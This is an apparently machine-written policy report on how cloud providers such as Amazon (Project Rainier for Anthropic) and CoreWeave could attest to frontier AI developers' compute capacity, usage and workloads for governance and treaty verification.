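# Frontier AI training on dedicated and owned clusters: how much cloud providers could attest

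## What a cloud provider would attest, and what it must see to do so

Compute attestation is a proposed way to check how much computing power, or "compute", an AI developer has or uses. A party other than the developer, usually the cloud provider whose computers it uses, would make a statement and back it with records or hardware features. A regulator or a competitor could then rely on that statement instead of the developer's word. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because training and serving such models takes very large numbers of specialized chips. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known of these chips, and Google and Amazon design their own.

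Many developers rent their compute from cloud companies. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, sets out the standard vocabulary. Under infrastructure as a service, the cloud company manages the underlying machines, while the customer controls the operating system and can run any software. The company meters each customer's use, typically to charge for it. Attestation schemes start from that meter because it means someone other than the developer already records the usage.

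### Why a developer's word is not enough

In September 2026 several heads of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, said that AI development needs to slow down. Any of them could in theory slow down alone, but competition discourages it. Their proposals therefore depend on collaboration and to some extent on regulation, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes. By early December the labs had agreed to hire outside auditors before the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). But whether a lab keeps a promise to slow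 down depends largely on its chips, and counting chips is a different job from monitoring model safety.

A company that cuts the compute it spends on building stronger models loses ground to one that only claims to have done so. States that sign a treaty face the same temptation to cheat, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm both that the compute they can see is used as the company says and that the company has no other compute hidden from them. Lifland argues that the way to cheat on almost any limit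 is to do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors. This applies even to rules that aren't about compute. For example, a rule that a company must wait before using a new model internally means little unless someone can confirm that none of its machines is running the model.

Governments have also relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found this in the EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order and the UK's voluntary testing scheme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more generally for outside verification of safety and security claims, because companies "grading their own homework" have a mixed record in many industries.

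### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Banks must verify their customers' identities, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that supply AI compute. The scheme sets a threshold in total operations (single calculations). The paper suggests setting it near the amount used to train the largest models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. A provider already bills by the chip-hour, one chip for one hour, and can convert chip-hours into operations. It would track each customer's total and issue warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access. The checks cover the company's registration, its directors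 and ultimate owners, and the general purpose of the work. The provider does not need to look at code or data.

Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because orders of that size go through a sales team and because developers tend to use either far less than the threshold or far more. They worried that customers might split a large job among several providers, as bank customers split transactions to stay under the $10,000 that triggers a report to the US government. They proposed that providers share information, as far as antitrust law allows.

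In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) widened the proposal to four roles for the provider. As a securer, the provider protects models and data with guards, locks and network defenses. As a record keeper, it records who used which machines and for how long. As a verifier, it checks a customer's statements against what it can observe. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws compute from customers that break the rules. Attestation draws on record keeping and verification. Verification requires the provider to judge whether the developer's account is true, beyond handing over logs on request.

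Cloud companies suit these roles because few of them have enough chips for frontier work, each typically serves several developers, and they already hold much of the necessary data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between late 2023 and early 2024 and found that providers often collect detailed measurements of customers' workloads to improve their own services.

Both papers were written when one could assume that most frontier training ran on clouds. Egan and Heim reasoned that AI required so much compute that it was impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own data centers. Heim and colleagues wrote that the most advanced research was taking place at or with hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Both papers did consider developers with their own machines. Egan and Heim treated covering them as a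 possible extension that would probably need new legal authority, and Heim and colleagues insisted that no company should escape the rules by labeling its use internal. But the tools they describe are meters, bills and customer accounts, which all require a seller and a buyer.

Heim and colleagues rely on the same assumption in their answer to job-splitting. They point out that each new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold were set just above today's models, a developer would have to split its next training run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and it would be hard to find that many large providers. This is a good argument when the developer must rent its compute, but it fails when the developer can put part of the run on its own chips.

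The US government took up part of the plan. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report any cluster of machines, connected by fast links, that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. It also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order demonstrates that cloud providers can feasibly report this information. That seems generous, because the rule on identifying customers was still a proposal when Heim and colleagues wrote, and Ansari concedes that nobody tested such reports against a company trying to mislead.

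### Capacity, usage and workload

A cloud provider could attest to claims of very different strength. A capacity claim states how many chips a developer has at a site. A usage claim states how many chip-hours the developer used, and when. A workload claim describes what the chips were doing, such as training a model or serving one to customers.

Capacity is the easiest thing to attest. The host, the company that supplies the computers, knows which machines it has assigned to a customer, which chips they contain and how the network links them, because it set them up. Heim and colleagues judge it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify this information. The attestation should include the network layout because chips without fast links between them are far less useful for training one large model together.

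A host that runs the machines also knows that they work, while an inspector who only counts them may not. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing machines during inspections.

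A usage claim adds time. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which cloud companies would report twice a year how much compute each large customer had received. The calculation is:

compute = peak operations per second of one chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak performance that it achieves. The host takes the time and the number of chips from its allocation logs and checks the resulting chip-hours against those it billed. If it cannot measure utilization directly, it assumes a standard value or estimates utilization from power consumption. Avellar and Grunewald designed the audits with export controls in mind, and rate them as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive.

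Estimates of how many chips a training run needs depend heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. But an H100 has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives about 38,000 chips for the same duration and utilization. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the peak and so halves the number of chips. A cloud provider would do better to attest to chip type and chip-hours, which it knows, and let readers convert them to operations.

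Bills are a good measure of use only when customers pay for machines as they need them. Heim and colleagues distinguish on-demand machines, which providers bill by the second or the hour, from machines that a customer reserves for days or months. A developer that has reserved a whole cluster pays for it around the clock, busy or idle, so its bill shows only how much capacity it reserved and for how long. To say how hard the chips worked, the provider needs telemetry, the measurements that a cluster produces as it runs. One of the simplest is power draw, which is much higher when a machine is under load than when it is idle, although it does not rise in step with the work done. Traffic between machines helps the provider work out which of them are working on the same job. The provider can measure both without any access to the customer's software. Counters inside the chips give a more exact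 figure, but reading them normally requires privileged software on the machine.

Even a rough usage claim sets a ceiling on what a customer could have computed on one host's machines, because computation there can't exceed chip-hours multiplied by peak speed. Suppose a developer promises to spend no more than 100 million chip-hours on training in a quarter, and a host attests that the developer used 60 million on its machines for all purposes. The developer's usage at that host didn't break the promise, but the developer may have used another 60 million chip-hours elsewhere. Confirming a limit on the total requires accounting for all of the developer's compute, and a cloud-based scheme can account only for the share that cloud companies run.

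Workload claims come closest to what rivals want to know, and they are the hardest for a host to make. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to be recognizable from the fairly constant activity of tens of thousands of chips, regular patterns of traffic among them, and little traffic with the outside world. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognize workloads from such signs. One set, trained on chip-level data from more than 3,000 workloads at an MIT computing center, reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model. Others were about as accurate on other kinds of computing, some using power draw alone. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small number of hardware configurations, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a workload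 by making it somewhat less efficient, and Ansari reports that no one has systematically tested the classifiers against disguised workloads.

The proposals of late 2026 would require finer distinctions than the one between training and serving. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to publish the share of its compute that goes to capabilities work, meaning anything that helps make its models stronger. That includes much of a company's internal inference, which is running existing models for its own staff and experiments. The developer would log every workload with its GPU-hours, the person or account behind it and, depending on the type of work, the model, code or data involved. An outside auditor would check the log. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown by a company under pressure to cheat, and estimate that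 additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

A host with only power meters and network switches could hardly supply such a log, because it would struggle to tell a chip serving a paying customer from one running the same model for the developer's researchers. But it can supply the total compute used, against which an auditor can check the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one scheme in which system software attaches to each workload record the GPU-hours that the workload took. If the verifier knows from another source how much compute the developer used overall, the developer can account for all of it only by disclosing every record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on similar bookkeeping, in which data center operators would keep a registry of workloads and show that a large enough portion of the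 available chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. A workload claim therefore depends on a sound usage claim, which in turn depends on a sound count of the chips.

### Who sees what at a data center

Egan and Heim, like Heim and colleagues, treat the compute provider as a single company. At a modern site, five companies may share the work. A building owner provides the halls and cooling, and a power supplier delivers the electricity. A chip owner holds title to the hardware but may never touch it. A cluster operator keeps the machines and their network running, and a developer runs its software on them. The entries below for the building owner and the power supplier are inferences from what each must measure to charge for its service.

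| Party | What it normally sees | What it could attest |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Who leases which halls, how much power and cooling they can supply, often the power each hall draws | An upper limit on capacity, and roughly when the site was busy |
| Power supplier | The electricity that the whole site draws over time | Whether a large site is running, and roughly how hard |
| Chip owner | Purchase and delivery records, serial numbers, the terms of any lease | Capacity at the time of delivery |
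| Cluster operator | Which machines each customer has, faults, power per machine, network traffic; chip activity too, unless the customer controls the operating system | Capacity and usage, and in broad terms workload |
| Developer | Code, data, models and the log of every job | Nothing, since attestation has to come from someone else |

The operator sees by far the most. When the operator and the developer are the same company, an outsider must rely on the other three. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection, but cautions that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives its false-alarm rate. Confusion with climate simulation is a small worry at a site where the only tenant is an AI company. It is more useful there to know whether the chips are training models or serving them.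 Heim and colleagues suggest that power draw over time may help distinguish the two, since chip activity tends to be constant in training and variable in serving.

### From shared cloud to full ownership

Frontier developers train on anything from ordinary shared clouds to sites they own outright. In a shared cloud, many customers use one pool of machines. The provider usually runs a hypervisor, software that divides each machine into virtual ones and keeps customers apart. This gives the provider privileged access to the machine, so it can measure chip activity. Its billing also closely tracks actual demand.

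A dedicated cluster is a group of connected chips reserved for one customer, but the cloud company often remains involved. Mell and Grance define a private cloud as infrastructure for the exclusive use of a single organization, and add that a third party may own, manage and operate it, on or off the organization's premises. Exclusive use keeps out other customers, but the cloud company may still own the chips, replace broken ones, run the network and read the power meters. Its evidence improves in one respect, because all the power use and network traffic on the cluster comes from a single developer, so the company doesn't have to separate one customer's activity from another's.

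With bare metal, the provider sees even less, because the customer rents whole machines without a hypervisor and is responsible for all the software on them. Heim and colleagues describe chip utilization and the chips' internal counters as difficult to collect in this arrangement. The provider still controls its network, however, and can still record power draw and count the machines. It can therefore attest to capacity as well as before and to usage somewhat less precisely, but it has to base claims about the workload on power and traffic patterns. A cluster can be both dedicated and bare metal, since "dedicated" refers to who shares the machines and "bare metal" to who controls their operating system.

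Under a direct lease, the developer rents a building with power and fills it with chips that it buys or leases. No cloud company is involved, and the developer or its contractor runs the network. The only outsiders are the landlord, the power supplier and perhaps a leasing company that knows how many chips it delivered. They could support a capacity claim and a rough usage claim. With full ownership there is no landlord, so the only outsiders are the power supplier and the sellers of the chips. For developers that supply their own compute, Heim and colleagues turn instead to stricter regulation, whistleblower schemes and direct inspection by the regulator. Chips that can sign statements about their own activity are another possibility.

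A good view of the cluster is of limited use if the host has reasons to misreport what it sees. Heim and colleagues saw this problem both in companies that host their own training and in partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. They wrote that when rapid AI progress benefits both host and customer, the two have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. They recommended additional outside scrutiny in such cases and, in the longer term, rules that make a provider's operating license or its access to the newest chips depend on staying sufficiently independent of its customers.

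## Project Rainier: a cluster Amazon owns and runs for Anthropic

Project Rainier is a set of very large computing sites that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It is close to the arrangement Egan and Heim had in mind, because a cloud company owns the chips, runs them and rents them to the developer. But one customer seems to take nearly the whole cluster, and AWS has designed its machines so that its own staff cannot look inside them.

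### The New Carlisle campus

The largest known Rainier site is near New Carlisle, in northern Indiana. It covers 1,200 acres, and construction began in September 2024, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a running record of the campus by the research institute Epoch AI, lists Amazon as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user.

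The chips are Trainium2s, which Amazon designed. Amazon puts 16 of them in each server and joins four servers into an "UltraServer" with its own high-speed NeuronLink cables. A second Amazon network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects the UltraServers within and between data centers. Amazon therefore develops the building, owns the chips and operates the cluster. Only the power supplier and Anthropic also have a direct view of what happens there.

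Epoch AI measures the campus's computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic. IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 H100e |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 H100e |
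| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 H100e |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 H100e |

These are outside estimates. Epoch AI usually sizes a data center by measuring its chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, as it explained in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). New Carlisle cools its machines with outside air, so it has no such equipment to measure. Epoch AI instead notes when each roof and set of backup generators looks complete, assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished, and draws on permits and press reports. The dates can slip. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI expected the campus to reach about 820,000 H100e in June, but it later moved the date to October.

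In October 2025 the head of AWS said publicly that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. A Trainium2 can perform 1.299 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and an H100 1.979 × 10¹⁵, so one Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e. The 500,000 chips therefore make about 328,000 H100e, which is fairly close to the 300,000 that Epoch AI had estimated from the roofs. By the same conversion, the capacity at the end of 2025 came to about 700,000 chips, and the 818,000 H100e of November 2026 would be about 1.25 million chips if all of them are Trainium2s.

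Power alone would have given a much worse estimate of New Carlisle's computing capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked the campus second in the world by IT power, ahead of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which has 824 MW. But Abilene had more computing capacity, at 1,019,000 H100e. Applying Abilene's ratio of capacity to power to New Carlisle would give almost 1.3 million H100e, over 50% too many, so a capacity claim has to include the type of chip.

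It also has to include the sites, because published figures for Rainier often combine several of them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Indiana campus would pass one million chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon's announcement used that number for all the Trainium2 chips running Claude. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, located the cluster in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. He also quoted an Amazon engineer's figure of 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is almost exactly the peak of one million Trainium2s, so it describes the chips' maximum speed rather than the speed they achieve.

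### Who uses the campus

The evidence that Anthropic has New Carlisle to itself is strong but indirect. OODA Loop, relaying a CNBC report, described the complex as "built exclusively to train and run models from Anthropic". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes from such reports that Anthropic is presumably the sole or predominant user. With less certainty, it also considers Anthropic's exclusive use of a large Amazon site in Mississippi likely. Satellite images can't show who rents the machines inside a hall, but Amazon's records of which customer has which machines could settle the question quickly.

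If Amazon attested to the capacity "used by Anthropic," it would have to say whether that included chips that serve Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic counted more than 100,000 customers who ran Claude on Bedrock, and some Rainier chips may serve them. Epoch AI counts such chips as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for the compute and books the revenue, but notes that a developer may lack operational control over them and be unable to move them to research. It estimates that serving Claude through other companies' platforms took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

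### The Nitro System

Amazon describes Rainier as a cluster in Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the AWS service that rents out computers. *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) describes Nitro as the platform beneath all modern EC2 machines. AWS designed Nitro to remove the privileged access that a hypervisor normally gives the host. It moved the work of connecting each machine to storage and networks onto dedicated cards, added a security chip, and kept only a minimal hypervisor that its staff cannot access.

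AWS calls the result "no operator access". AWS says no person or system can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's machine or read the customer's encrypted storage. Staff doing maintenance can only send commands from a short list. The system logs each command, and none of them returns customer data. AWS engineers therefore can't debug a rare fault on the machine where it occurs. They have to reproduce it with the customer's help on separate test hardware.

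The protection extends to Trainium machines. AWS listed Trainium among the covered chips in an April 2024 post quoted by AWSInsider (2024), and its current page on confidential computing includes the data that customers send to an AI chip. AWS has also written the restriction into its service terms, and Anthropic may have negotiated terms of its own. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and, according to AWS (2026), affirmed all of its security claims. That review came before Rainier, so it supports the general design more than the machines in Indiana.

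Nitro was a response to customers' worries about their data, and it protects content. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* define content as the software and data that customers bring and the results they compute. The definition excludes account and billing information, as well as resource identifiers and similar items that AWS needs to manage its machines. AWS could therefore state how many Trainium2s Anthropic held from one date to another without revealing content or weakening Nitro, though it would probably want Anthropic's consent or a legal order before giving the figures to a regulator.

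### What Amazon can still measure

Amazon needs a lot of information to run the campus. It has to know which machines it has assigned to Anthropic so it can bill for them, and which are broken so it can repair them. AWS says Nitro continuously monitors and verifies each machine's hardware and firmware. Amazon owns the EFA network, so it can measure how much traffic there is between UltraServers. It also has to distribute a gigawatt of electricity among the buildings without overloading any part of the system, which would be hard without meters in each hall and probably on each rack.

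The customer may have access to the most useful measurements. Trainium chips keep running counts of the operations they perform and the time they spend in use. AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Runtime* list an August 2026 update that made both counts available as live values and a July update that added live power readings for each part of a chip. The driver that supplies these numbers and AWS's monitoring tool both run inside the customer's operating system. The tool collects measurements every five seconds by default. Anthropic can therefore read an operation count for every chip it rents, but it is unclear whether AWS can read the same counts from outside.

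AWS could probably change that. It writes the firmware on the Nitro cards and can update it while the machines run, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. Nitro components never initiate communication with outside systems, as AWS's *Passive communications design* explains, but they respond to a fixed set of commands. A new command could return only a chip's hours in use. Customers might still object to a detailed record of chip activity, but an hourly total for a whole building would reveal far less about their work.

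### How well Amazon could support each claim

Amazon is about as well placed as anyone could be to attest to the cluster's capacity, because it designed the chips, installed them, wired them together and keeps them running. If it claimed to have machines in buildings without roofs, satellite images would show that the claim was false. A false report would more likely understate the number of chips, which is harder to detect by satellite. But each building can draw about 57 MW, and the power supplier's meter would show if the campus used much more electricity than its declared chips could.

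Amazon's control of the whole chain does remove one useful check. When a host runs Nvidia chips, an auditor can compare the host's count with Nvidia's sales records. Amazon is both the seller and the buyer of Trainium, so the auditor would have to go to the factories that make the chips. The companies also have large financial interests in each other. By April 2026 Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic had committed over $100 billion to AWS over ten years. This is the kind of partnership in which Heim and colleagues feared collusion. An auditor should have access to Amazon's underlying records and to the site, so that it doesn't have to rely on a signed letter from Amazon.

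Usage is harder to attest than capacity. AWS can state precisely how many chip-hours it made available to Anthropic, excluding time when machines were broken or under repair. But Anthropic seems to have reserved the whole campus, so this figure adds little to the capacity claim. Power readings would show how much of the time the chips were busy. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers consume 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so actual usage could be well below the chip-hours made available. To get a good estimate of the number of operations performed, an auditor would want readings from the chips' own counters. Anthropic would probably have to supply these, with Amazon checking them against power draw.

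Amazon's evidence is weakest on what the chips are being used for. Albergotti reported that most Rainier chips were serving models to users, and that Anthropic trained on some of them in the evening and paused during the day, when demand rose. This pattern would not fit the 2024 picture of a training run, in which tens of thousands of chips work steadily for months. Amazon might notice the nightly change, since training requires the UltraServers to exchange data at regular intervals. But much of the traffic stays on the NeuronLinks inside each UltraServer and never reaches the EFA network. Amazon can meter requests that arrive through Bedrock, so it could at least separate that customer traffic from the rest.

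Some of Amazon's engineers surely know more than the meters show. Amazon says that its chip designers and Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily, about everything from low-level optimization to future chips, and that feedback from Claude's training shapes the designs. This knowledge would help Amazon notice if Anthropic gave an implausible account. But it is poor evidence for an attestation, because Anthropic chooses what to share and Amazon would partly be repeating Anthropic's own claims.

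An existing AWS component, NitroTPM, could support a stronger workload claim. It lets a customer prove cryptographically which software a machine has started. Anthropic could prepare a system image that includes a logging program and let an auditor inspect it. Each machine would then produce a signed fingerprint of what it had loaded, and the auditor would compare it with the fingerprint of the approved image. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes images that even the customer's own staff can't enter once they are running, which would make the log hard to alter. The fingerprint would prove that the logging program is present, but not that the program can tell a training job from another job, so most of the difficulty would be in writing that program. The auditor would also need fingerprints from every machine, since a few thousand unchecked machines could run a lot of computation.

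### From chips to training operations

The formula for usage from Avellar and Grunewald's audits shows how much a capacity claim leaves open. Suppose Amazon attests only that Anthropic has 818,000 H100e at New Carlisle. Assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed:

818,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second

At that rate, the campus takes about 43 hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. In 90 days it performs about 5 × 10²⁷, fifty times the threshold. One of the 18 buildings alone would reach the threshold in about a month. In 16-bit arithmetic, reaching it would take about twice as long.

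The 40% is a guess, so a verifier who wants a firm ceiling would have to assume 100%, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days. The true amount could be far lower. If Anthropic trained on a quarter of the chips for ten hours a night, again at 40%, it would do about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same period, less than a twentieth of the ceiling. The capacity claim is equally consistent with both figures and with no training at all.

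Even the ceiling applies only to work done at New Carlisle. The EFA network can connect machines in different data centers, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of two Amazon sites in Mississippi, which together had about 380,000 H100e by June 2026. Amazon could also attest to those sites, but not to the chips Anthropic rents from other companies or the sites Anthropic has begun to lease directly.

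Chip-hour records improve on this, partly because they track the campus as it grows. By Epoch AI's dates, New Carlisle averaged about 650,000 H100e from January through November 2026, so applying the November figure to the whole period would overstate the available compute by about a quarter. Records of active time would also exclude the hours when chips sat idle, and records for each group of machines would show whether a large group changed its behavior every evening. An auditor could then check Anthropic's log of its jobs against Amazon's total.

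The total would have to be very accurate to rule out a hidden training run. At 40% utilization, 10²⁶ operations take about 35 million H100e-hours. The campus provides almost 1.8 billion in 90 days, so a run of that size would use 2% of them. Dean and Larsen hoped to reduce the error in a company's compute accounts to about 6%, but at New Carlisle that error could conceal a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations every quarter. Chip-hour records from a site this large can show whether a developer has cut its total compute by a third, but not whether it has stayed below a threshold set for the models of 2023.

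## CoreWeave: long leases of whole machines from a smaller cloud

CoreWeave is one of the largest neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 850 MW of active power across 43 data centers and says nine of the ten leading model providers are customers. Like Amazon at New Carlisle, CoreWeave owns the chips and runs them for the developer. But it buys the chips from Nvidia, leases buildings from other companies, and spreads its capacity over many sites, which average about 20 MW each. It also rents out whole machines without a hypervisor, which could limit how much it can observe.

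### Paying for years in advance

CoreWeave earned 98% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from customers with long contracts, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. At the end of March, customers had agreed to pay $98.8 billion for capacity that CoreWeave had yet to deliver. It expected to earn 36% of this within two years, 39% in the next two, and the rest by the end of the seventh year. *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki that quotes CoreWeave's filings, describes the contracts as take-or-pay, so customers owe the money whether or not they use the chips.

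OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. It added $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September, for a total of $22.4 billion. Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe these as deals for training in *CoreWeave*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meta signed a six-year contract worth $14.2 billion in September 2025. Other large contracts must have followed, because CoreWeave's backlog of contracted and expected revenue rose from $55.6 billion, as reported in November 2025 (Gerut, 2025), to about $132.5 billion a year later (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026).

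These sums give only a rough idea of how many chips a developer has. At $3 per chip-hour, an example price that Nanos and colleagues use, OpenAI's $22.4 billion would pay for about 170,000 chips for five years. That would be 170,000 H100e if the chips were H100s, or about 430,000 if they were Nvidia's newer GB200s, which Epoch AI counts as about 2.5 H100e each. The newer chips probably cost more per hour, though. The actual number of chips would be in CoreWeave's own records.

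A few customers provide most of CoreWeave's revenue. Microsoft accounted for 62% in 2024, according to Fortune's (2025) report on CoreWeave's IPO filing. In the first quarter of 2026, two unnamed customers accounted for 45% and 20%. The larger was probably Microsoft, given its share in 2024. Future revenue looks less concentrated. By the third quarter of 2025, no customer made up more than about 35% of the backlog, down from about 85% for the largest at the start of the year, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

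### What CoreWeave controls on a bare-metal machine

CoreWeave uses the term "bare metal" for any machine without a hypervisor, but it still supplies the operating system on most of its products. Nanos and colleagues list three offerings. Two are managed clusters in which CoreWeave runs Kubernetes, a program that distributes work across machines, and one of these adds a job queue called Slurm. The third provides machines without a managed scheduler.

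A machine holds no data of its own when it first powers on. It connects to an internal CoreWeave system, which sends it an operating system and network settings, as CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle* explains. CoreWeave then updates the firmware, tests the chips, checks the cables and assigns the machine to a customer.

The network card keeps customers apart in place of a hypervisor. It is a small computer with its own processors and operating system. CoreWeave uses it to confirm that the machine has joined the right customer's cluster and belongs to the right private networks. The card also filters traffic into and out of the cluster and exports logs and measurements. Because the card runs separately from the main machine, the customer can't switch it off just by installing different software.

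On a managed cluster, CoreWeave maintains the operating system image, the drivers for the chips and the network, and the central Kubernetes software that assigns jobs. The customer supplies the programs and data and runs them in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the customer solely responsible for the contents of those containers.

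CoreWeave also collects detailed measurements from its chips, even though it rents the servers as bare metal. CoreWeave's *Hardware observability* says that an Nvidia monitoring tool comes installed on every server and reports measurements from each chip. CoreWeave has added its own tools because Nvidia's leaves out some temperature sensors that help to find failing parts. Across all its customers, it gathers more than 200 million measurements per second. A host that supplies the operating system can routinely collect chip utilization, which Heim and colleagues expected to be difficult on bare metal.

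Large training runs need this monitoring because they break often. Nanos and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. Customers pay CoreWeave a premium partly because it finds and replaces faulty machines quickly.

CoreWeave sees much less when the customer runs its own software. It still configures the machine at delivery, checks the wiring, and monitors the InfiniBand network, the fast links that join machines for training. It records when a link fails and recovers, but doesn't automatically repair the machine. *Node lifecycle* lists no continuous chip measurements for these machines. Very large customers can also use their machines' management controllers, small separate processors that can restart a machine and typically read its power and temperature. CoreWeave keeps control of the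 network through which customers reach these controllers.

| What CoreWeave can observe | Managed cluster | Customer's own software |
|---|---|---|
| Machines assigned and how they connect | Yes | Yes |
| Link failures on the training network | Yes | Yes |
| Power drawn by machines or racks | Yes | Probably |
| Chip activity | Yes | Only if the customer shares it |
| Jobs that the customer starts | Yes, through Kubernetes | No |
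| Code and data | Only if staff log in | No |

CoreWeave employees can log in to physical servers with administrator rights after filing a request, whereas no one can log in to a customer's machine on Amazon's Nitro System. CoreWeave's *Support Access Management* describes an optional feature that also requires the customer's approval, ends access after eight hours and records the commands employees enter. On a managed cluster, a smaller cloud company may therefore be able to see more than Amazon can. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Meta use managed clusters or run their own software.

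### Capacity, usage and workload at CoreWeave

CoreWeave could attest to capacity very well under either arrangement. It knows which machines each customer has, and it tests the layout of the InfiniBand network on managed clusters several times a day. An auditor could compare CoreWeave's list of machines with Nvidia's sales records, which isn't possible for Amazon's own chips. Nvidia invests in CoreWeave and is also a customer, so those records are not entirely independent. But CoreWeave had almost $25 billion of debt in March 2026, and lenders who accept chips as collateral have their own reasons to check that the chips exist.

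The auditor should rely on allocation records rather than contracts. Some contracts let CoreWeave resell capacity that a customer has reserved, and when it does, the customer has fewer chips than it signed for. CoreWeave could probably find a buyer for idle machines quickly, since its chief executive described its capacity as "sold out" in August 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). CoreWeave's financial accounts are also a weaker source than its machine records, because the company reported in its filing for early 2026 that it was still working to fix "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting.

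CoreWeave has better evidence of usage than bills, which are a poor guide when customers pay for idle chips. It owes customers credits if their machines are unavailable for too long, so both sides have a financial reason to track downtime, with opposing interests. Since September 2026, CoreWeave has also offered exports of hourly usage records in a standard format. These records probably show how long a customer held each machine, but not how hard its chips worked.

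One of CoreWeave's maintenance routines also provides a record of when machines are idle. CoreWeave tests idle machines in managed clusters every hour, using all of their chips for 20 to 30 minutes. A test doesn't start if a customer's job holds the chips, and it stops if such a job arrives. A machine that completes tests all day is therefore doing little for the customer. A machine that completes no tests may also be idle, because a job can block them by reserving chips it doesn't use. A few kinds of job don't stop the tests, so an auditor would have to check each cluster's settings.

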